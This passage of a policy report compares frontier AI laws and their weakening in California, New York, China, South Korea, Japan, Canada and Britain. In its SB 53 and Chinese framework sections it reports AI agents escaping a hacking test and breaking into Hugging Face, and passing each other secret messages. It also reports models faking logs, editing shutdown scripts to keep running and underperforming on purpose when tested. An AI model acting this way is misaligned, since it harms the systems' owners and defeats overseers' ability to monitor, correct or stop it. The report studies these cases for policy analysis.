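| Safety framework | Detailed protocol, in place before training | Published framework, reviewed every year |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
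| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Liability | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first harmful violation and 30 percent for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a model whose computing cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and $150 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a smaller share for larger companies.

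The shutdown requirement was the part of SB 1047 closest to the control problem, and a developer can build an off switch without having solved alignment. But the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so companies would not have had to shut down models that other people had downloaded, which would have been impossible. The switch also would not have reached a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

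The ban on unreasonable risk was harder to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for that risk. Courts would have had to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, partly by comparing its protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. That standard would have risen as the industry improved, but stayed low if all developers were careless.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he had three main objections to the bill. It covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It took no account of how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions. And it did not rest on enough evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities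 were heading. As one source of better evidence, Newsom pointed to the American AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration converted into CAISI nine months later.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the veto message criticized the bill for, among other things, not going far enough. Newsom did call for a broader law in his first objection, and in his second for a law about how AI is used, which France, Germany and Italy had wanted in Europe. SB 53 satisfies neither objection, because it has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exempts companies with lower revenue from most duties, and doesn't address how people use a model. Only his demand for evidence had much influence on SB 53.

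Newsom also faced political pressure. Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". The president of the state's chamber of commerce thanked him for the veto in a statement published by CalChamber, saying the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom raised the same worry about innovation in his veto message, but we can't tell how much the lobbying influenced him.

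### What the expert report changed

Newsom chose three academic leaders to run the study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and others check that evidence.

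The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained how the experts' recommendations related to SB 53. The experts wanted to make AI companies disclose their risk assessments, and cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. They wanted to require developers to report incidents and allow users to report them too. They also wanted officials to be able to change a threshold or replace computing power with a different measure.

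When Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. After the report appeared, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which his office said turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The Assembly committee then took more from the report, including a duty to disclose when a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Up to this point, lawmakers had used the report to strengthen the bill.

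Early in September, legislators narrowed the bill again, which the committee wrote was "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. The state's technology department will only advise the legislature on updates.

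None of these cuts came with a finding that the original duties would have failed. At least two weakened parts of the law that the experts had considered important: independent checking and an easy way to update the thresholds. The cuts also did not immediately win over the opponents. When the committee met on 11 September, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill and the state's chamber of commerce still wanted changes, although some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

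Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes to SB 53 for narrowing who qualified for protection. The law's own protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law and so may be little help if the danger is legal.

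### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The final version changed it considerably:

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those spending over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with published disclosures |
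| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

Neither version of New York's RAISE Act required a shutdown capability, and the final one requires no outside audits. Hochul kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's SB 53 sets, and gained a staffed office to oversee developers, which SB 53 lacks. Otherwise the two states now have similar rules, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both.

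Hochul was copying a political settlement that had worked in California. New York had no equivalent of Newsom's expert study, and she signed before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there was no experience with California's law to learn from.

### What the laws have produced

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's SB 53 has results to judge. The largest developers already had safety frameworks, which SB 53 legally requires them to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents explaining how they comply. A large developer can still loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

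She was speaking at a hearing about the law's first serious test. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents left each other secret messages on a message board they had found, and about 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

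SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, and faking logs looks a lot like that. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The deception must also "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether the faked logs did.

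Another possible reason is that developers have to report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed this threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. But he acknowledged that Anthropic could not see other developers' training data, so his explanation is uncertain.

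His claim that most of Anthropic's own 2026 models fell below the threshold was better supported. SB 53 counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original run, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure does too. California therefore doesn't require a transparency report from Anthropic for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with the higher threshold, but since June it has recommended 10^25, the EU's figure. McCandlish expects that change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

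Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That fits the attack better than anything in SB 53. But until 2027, SB 1047 would also have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, it would not have covered them either.

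Europe did somewhat better. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the attack was reportable under EU law, but that similar attacks in future may not be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that even the EU doesn't require an independent investigation afterwards. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

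Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, although the safety employees the law protects can sue a developer that retaliates against them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

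### Attempts to override the states

Several members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight who wrote to Newsom, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and some members have tried to stop the states from having their own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters said companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Republican leaders tried to revive preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in that year's defence bill, but failed.

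President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. Wiener called the order outrageous and suggested making SB 53 the national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Members of Congress put preemption clauses into federal AI bills in 2026 and later dropped them.

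The moratorium would have been a far bigger step than SB 53. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, so nobody could have found out how well those laws worked. SB 53 restricts California's cities and counties in a similar way on a smaller scale, by overriding any rule they adopted after 2024 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Learning or dilution?

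The best argument for calling this learning is that SB 53 was designed to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with many co-authors, presents the law as a response to the dilemma of regulating AI too early or too late. Making companies disclose what they know is a reasonable way to handle that dilemma. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its evaluations and make sure it hears about serious incidents. This assessment comes partly from people who designed the approach, since one co-author, Cuéllar, helped lead the state's study. He has since joined Anthropic.

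The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors a small law on principle, because it leaves room for experiments and bases rules on demonstrated risks. This argument would be more persuasive if SB 53 were better at detecting such risks. When AI agents broke into another company's systems, the state had no right to a report because nobody was hurt, the models were too small, or an official judged the deception not dangerous enough.

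Critics think legislators simply gave in. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

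Legislators who wanted a stronger bill could defend accepting a narrower one on practical grounds. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and another veto would have left California with nothing. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That is plausible for audits, which would have begun in 2026. But the earlier veto doesn't explain why Newsom would sign only a narrower version of what his own experts had recommended.

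California's veto was partly a request for better evidence, which the state then collected. It appears to have learned from its study in the early summer of 2025, then weakened the resulting bill in September. Those cuts and New York's both look like ordinary bargaining.

### The five questions

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the problem? | Yes: duty of care and shutdown | Partly: disclosure of how companies manage risks, including loss of control | Partly: the same |
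| Departure from existing policy? | Large: release ban, audits and heavy penalties | Modest: much of it was already company practice | Modest: similar duties and a new office |
| Who can undo it? | The legislature or Congress | The legislature or Congress | The legislature or Congress |
| Information? | Would have produced audits and early incident reports | Some, but no required report on the Hugging Face attack | None before 2027 |
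| Effect on the next step? | Yes: the veto led to the study | Some: a hearing and calls for amendments | Too early to judge |
| Verdict | Non-incremental, and never adopted | Incremental | Incremental on paper |

California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. After that date, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed. If its first report contains no incidents, after a year in which models broke into several companies, that would be good evidence that legislators set the reporting threshold too high.

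## Did China, South Korea, Japan, Canada and the UK follow the same pattern?

California and New York narrowed their laws through bargaining between legislators, governors and companies. If democratic bargaining were the only reason for small steps, China should have taken bigger ones, because its leaders face no opposition party or competitive elections. China did go further in one respect, by requiring companies since August 2023 to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. No Western government adopted such a rule in those years, but Chinese officials mostly check the content of the chatbot's answers. China has published increasingly detailed warnings about keeping frontier models under human control, but few binding rules. The other four countries are democracies, and none had a binding rule for frontier models in force before 2026.

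### Clearance before release in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. They cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. Clearance works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, or pays an outside firm to do so.
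2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office.
3. Provincial officials run their own tests and forward the file to Beijing.
4. If the CAC accepts the file, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch it.

By the end of 2024, the list contained 302 services.

The tests are unusually precise. Under technical guidance from February 2024, companies were to write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a model that refused everything would fail.

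A national standard followed in April 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers 31 kinds of risk, in areas such as content, discrimination, fair business practices, individual rights and reliability. They conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. A model that would deceive its developers or copy itself elsewhere could do very well on these tests.

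The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without clearance. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests.

Even China loosened its rules between draft and adoption. The CAC's April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. After public comments, the final version required companies only to take effective measures to make content more accurate.

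### Three frameworks on loss of control

China's warnings about frontier AI are in a separate series of non-binding documents. TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, has published one every September since 2024.

China's TC260 *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. It warned that AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The remedies for ethical risks began with filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little against a model that was seeking power.

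The 2025 revision gave the problem more weight. It described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before an AI system sought power, and added preventing loss of control to its governing principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

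The revision also recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). These controls resemble the off switch in California's vetoed SB 1047 and would be just as useless against a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

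TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes real cases, no longer hypothetical ones, of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of isolation into outside systems. It attributes this behavior partly to inadequate alignment during training, which leaves models without a firm grasp of safety rules. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its development.

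Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

Some of these warnings have led to more practical measures. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers are supposed to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

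Chinese companies also made promises, much as AI companies had in Washington and Seoul. In December 2024, 17 developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment. Five more joined in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results, so outsiders can't judge what difference the promise made.

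Official testing remains weak on the control problem. In July 2026, the authorities began building a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). When TC260 released its third framework, CAC official Wang Zhiwei acknowledged that China still urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

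### A planned law and a warning from the Party

China has no general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency announced that China would speed up work on a comprehensive law. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that officials will first sum up the country's experience of governing AI. They also plan safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These would close the gap left by the Interim Measures if they covered training and internal use, but Wang did not say whether they would.

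Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

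The essay's recommendations are much more cautious than its diagnosis. 青原 argues that no country has enough experience to serve as a model, and that governments should proceed gradually, leave room for experiments and draw red lines, which the essay does not specify. It suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, to build trust. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it also puts the easy problems first, as the neglect hypothesis predicts.

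Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports that assessment in *Trump on superintelligence* but cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view and that it does not call for slower development. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting was short and added little.

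### Is China experimenting on purpose?

China arguably regulated AI in small steps, an approach close to Lindblom's method. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023, chatbots that August and the labelling of AI-generated content in 2025. Each set of rules covered a limited field, and officials could reuse what they had already built. For example, the 2022 rules created a registry of algorithms that chatbot developers later had to use.

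Officials describe their approach in similar terms. In 2024 TC260 promised "agile governance" that would adapt as the risks changed. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told China National Radio's website (央广网) that China uses regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, to leave room for correcting errors. The planned law is also supposed to draw on experience.

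But a government's claim to be flexible is weak evidence unless it has published a finding and changed a rule because of it. The CAC publishes the names of cleared services but not their test scores. The accuracy requirement was removed before anyone had tried it. And the third framework cites industry reports for its examples of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of tests, so that lesson did not come from China's clearance system.

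China may have other reasons to avoid a broad law. Sheehan and Singer find that its leaders currently give more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that the binding rules came from efforts to control politically sensitive content. Officials know what they want from content regulation and seem to have adjusted their methods with experience, but on frontier safety they have revised their documents more than their binding rules.

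This could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer judge that China tends to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a list of necessary standards four months after its first framework, and began work on a standard for grading risks ten days after its second. The CAC could add tests for deception or self-replication to its existing clearance procedure without creating a new regulator. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend compulsory evaluations for catastrophic risks and safety frameworks for frontier developers.

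### South Korea: a duty few companies may have

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its provisions support the AI industry, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, or regulate "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and lending.

One article on frontier safety requires developers of systems above a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions about how advanced and dangerous the system is. SB 53 uses the same threshold, and both laws may miss some leading models. But the government can change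 this threshold by decree, without new legislation.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of the maximum under California's SB 53. A developer that neglects the frontier duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest.

A one-year grace period without fines does little harm if developers submit risk assessments and officials use them to improve the decree. But if no model meets the conditions, the ministry will get no assessments to learn from, and the grace period will only postpone the penalties.

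### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with official policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise those responsible. The act sets no fines and places no special duties on frontier developers. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

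Japan did more about frontier models outside this law. It opened a small AI safety institute in February 2024. It had also led the Hiroshima Process in 2023, while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. That process produced a voluntary code under which developers of advanced AI should test their models, reduce risks and report publicly on the models' limitations. In 2025 companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered a common questionnaire on how they were following the code, so outsiders can compare their answers.

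The Japanese approach is easy to revise and places almost no burden on companies, but it depends entirely on their voluntary cooperation, and most frontier developers are foreign. If one of them refused to explain an incident, Japan could not penalize it under the act.

### Canada: a bill lost with its parliament

Canada started earlier than most, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The bill mainly concerned "high-impact" systems that might injure people or discriminate against them. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have added duties for developers of general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing risks before release.

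Canada's parliament never voted on the final version of the bill, which was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills. Critics had attacked the bill for leaving too much to later regulations, but it lapsed because of a crisis in the governing party, not because anyone had found that its frontier duties would fail.

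The next government chose not to bring the bill back and had introduced no replacement by the end of 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, thought the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and wanted to focus on the economic benefits. Canada's remaining frontier safety measures were a voluntary code from 2023 and an AI safety institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute addressed the unsolved safety problem directly by supporting Britain's Alignment Project, whereas the bill would have addressed it only indirectly.

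### Britain: the missing bill

Of the five countries, Britain had the most capable testing institute but the least AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, included a vaguer version of the promise. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

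This would have been a small step, since the leading companies had already agreed to be tested. But ministers postponed it in early 2025, reportedly because they wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By that summer they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Combining the two meant that the frontier rules had to wait for a bitter, largely unrelated dispute between AI companies and the creative industries to be settled.

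Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government had still not kept its promise, and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. Parliament did make it a crime that year to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, but this was a different problem, with an identifiable victim and an obvious remedy.

In late 2026 Britain still relied on the companies' consent. Unless parliament passed a law, the companies could decline even the independent checks that Andy Burnham proposed that November. Following Øvald's argument, we would look for this kind of neglect, in which a government makes a commitment but doesn't act on it. It would be unfair to call Britain's whole record neglect, because the same governments kept paying for the institute and for alignment research.

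### The five questions in five countries

China's leaders had the power and administrative capacity to make frontier safety tests compulsory but had not done so by late 2026, so democratic bargaining can't be the whole explanation for small steps. International competition probably mattered in all five countries, and officials everywhere lacked a reliable test of alignment to write into law. They also lacked information about what was going wrong. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

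| Question | China | South Korea | Japan | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Clearance rules; safety frameworks | AI Basic Act | AI Promotion Act; Hiroshima code | Lapsed bill; institute and voluntary code | Promised bill |
| Aimed at the problem? | Clearance: no, mostly content. Frameworks: partly | One article; the rest covers other harms and industry | Act: no. Code: partly | Bill: slightly, after amendments. Institute: yes | Yes |
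| Departure from existing policy? | Clearance: large. Frameworks: small | Moderate: new duties, tiny fines | Small: no penalties | Bill: large, but never adopted. Institute: small | None so far |
| Who can undo it? | The CAC and other central authorities | The legislature; the government can change the threshold | Act: the legislature. Code: companies, by ignoring it | Institute: the government | Ministers, by not introducing it |
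| Information? | Yes, but test results stay with officials | Reports to the ministry, if any model qualifies | Some, from companies' public answers | Some, from the institute's research | None |
| Effect on the next step? | Frameworks led to standards; the planned law may draw on experience | Too early to judge | Little visible | None visible from the bill | None |
| Verdict | Clearance: outside the test. Frameworks: incremental, but only just | Incremental on paper | Act: outside the test. Code: incremental | Institute: incremental. Bill: never adopted | Symbolic so far |

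## Did evidence drive the steps and reversals, or ordinary politics?

Most of the reversals followed a change of government or complaints from industry. Evidence had more influence on what governments added, especially in 2026. We can infer more about governments' motives from reversals, because officials who undo or shrink a measure usually give a reason, which we can compare with what had just happened. We can infer little from the size of a step, because small steps were common under very different political systems.

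### Twelve reversals

The last column is a judgement about the most likely trigger, and in several cases people could reasonably disagree with it.

| Date | What changed | Stated reason | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Wrong models covered, too little evidence | Industry pressure, though the request for evidence was real |
| January 2025 | Canada's AI bill lapses | Parliament suspended | Change of government |
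| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order | Barrier to innovation | Change of government |
| Early 2025 | Britain postpones its frontier AI bill | Reportedly, staying aligned with Washington | Change of government in the US |
| May 2025 | US rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Burden on companies, offence to allies | Change of government and industry pressure |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | Opposition to censorship and regulation | Change of government |
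| September 2025 | California narrows SB 53 | Opponents' concerns | Industry pressure |
| December 2025 | New York narrows the RAISE Act | Consistency with California | Industry pressure |
| June 2026 | US cuts its planned review of new models from 90 days to 30 | American competitiveness | Industry pressure |
| June 2026 | US replaces Biden's memorandum on AI and national security | Faster military adoption | Change of government, after a long delay |
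| June 2026 | US lifts export controls on two Anthropic models after 18 days | Unclear | Unclear, possibly new evidence |
| July 2026 | EU delays its high-risk rules | Standards and authorities not ready | Evidence of cost, with some industry pressure |

Lindblom's idea of correction by experience requires a policy to run long enough for people to see its effects. Officials changed eight of these twelve policies before anyone had to comply with them. The other four, which had been operating, were Biden's reporting requirement, the American institute, the national security memorandum and the export controls. Officials cited no results when they changed the first two. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the memorandum's replacement as an instruction to speed up adoption. That change seems to reflect a new aim more than a failure of the old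 policy.

The European delay fits Lindblom's idea best, because officials had tried to prepare for the rules and found they couldn't. The lifting of the export controls might fit if the Commerce Department learned something about the models in those 18 days. The other ten don't fit. The veto of SB 1047 led to an expert study, but nobody could have had experience with a bill that never took effect.

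Governments seem to have used evidence mainly when tightening their policies. California strengthened SB 53 after reading its experts' report, the EU asked more questions after models escaped from tests, and Britain's prime minister acted on a letter from the institute. When governments loosened their policies, they rarely claimed to have found that the danger was smaller than they had thought. A list of reversals makes governments look worse at learning than they are, because it leaves out the measures they added.

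### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule was the largest measure on the list that the American government dropped without ever enforcing it. The Commerce Department published it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, to control who could buy advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that it sorted the world into three groups:

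- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- China and countries under an American arms embargo stayed under tight restrictions.
- Buyers anywhere else could get roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. A data-centre company that met the security standards could apply for up to 320,000 by the end of 2027.

The rule also put the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally have refused a licence to send the weights outside the group of partners. The controls were somewhat relevant to frontier safety, since a developer can't control a model once it has been stolen or exported. But their main purpose was to keep American technology away from rivals.

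Chip and AI executives told the Biden administration that the rule would hold back development. EU officials worried about their supply of chips, and they had reason to, because only ten of the 27 member states were among the close partners. On 13 May, two days before companies would have had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened American firms and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-rate.

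Those predictions may have been right, but evidence would have begun to appear if officials had waited two more days. The episode also makes rivalry with China look like a weak explanation for the direction of policy. Biden's officials wanted the rule to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Its opponents replied that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Both arguments are reasonable, so an official who wanted to beat China could have supported either policy.

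### From Bletchley to Paris and Delhi

International summits shifted their emphasis away from safety over the same period. Bletchley was called a safety summit, but the Paris meeting of 10–11 February 2025 was called an action summit, and President Macron used it to promote adoption and investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that attendance grew from about 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley to more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. France also announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Safety was almost absent from the official Paris documents, although researchers discussed loss of control at some side events.

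Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American delegation reportedly disliked the references to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

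Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", which, taken at face value, means the text was too weak. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, instead attributed Britain's refusal to sign to its wish to stay close to the US and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The two accounts could both be true, but Britain's postponement of its frontier bill at about the same time makes Tasioulas's more convincing.

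New evidence can't explain the change at the Paris summit. The first full International AI Safety Report had appeared about a week earlier and gave governments no reason to relax. Trump's return to office doesn't explain all of it, because France had chosen the summit's name and theme before the American election. In December 2024, Leicht (2024) was already complaining in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts "a central priority". France had a national AI company and wanted investment, so it had ordinary economic reasons to choose a more cheerful subject than safety.

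The Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its declaration called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed it, this time including the US.

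In Delhi, companies also made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment has much to do with keeping a model under control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" but that the topic had not reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Stuart Russell was more generous and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

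Bletchley's declaration had 29 signatories, Paris's 61 and Delhi's 88. Governments probably found it easier to agree as the safety commitments weakened. India also had different priorities from Britain's. Many governments at the Delhi summit worried more about being shut out of AI than about losing control of it, which is reasonable for a country with no frontier developer.

### What lobbying can explain

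The number of organisations lobbying the US federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks American political money. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that total includes lobbying on many other subjects.

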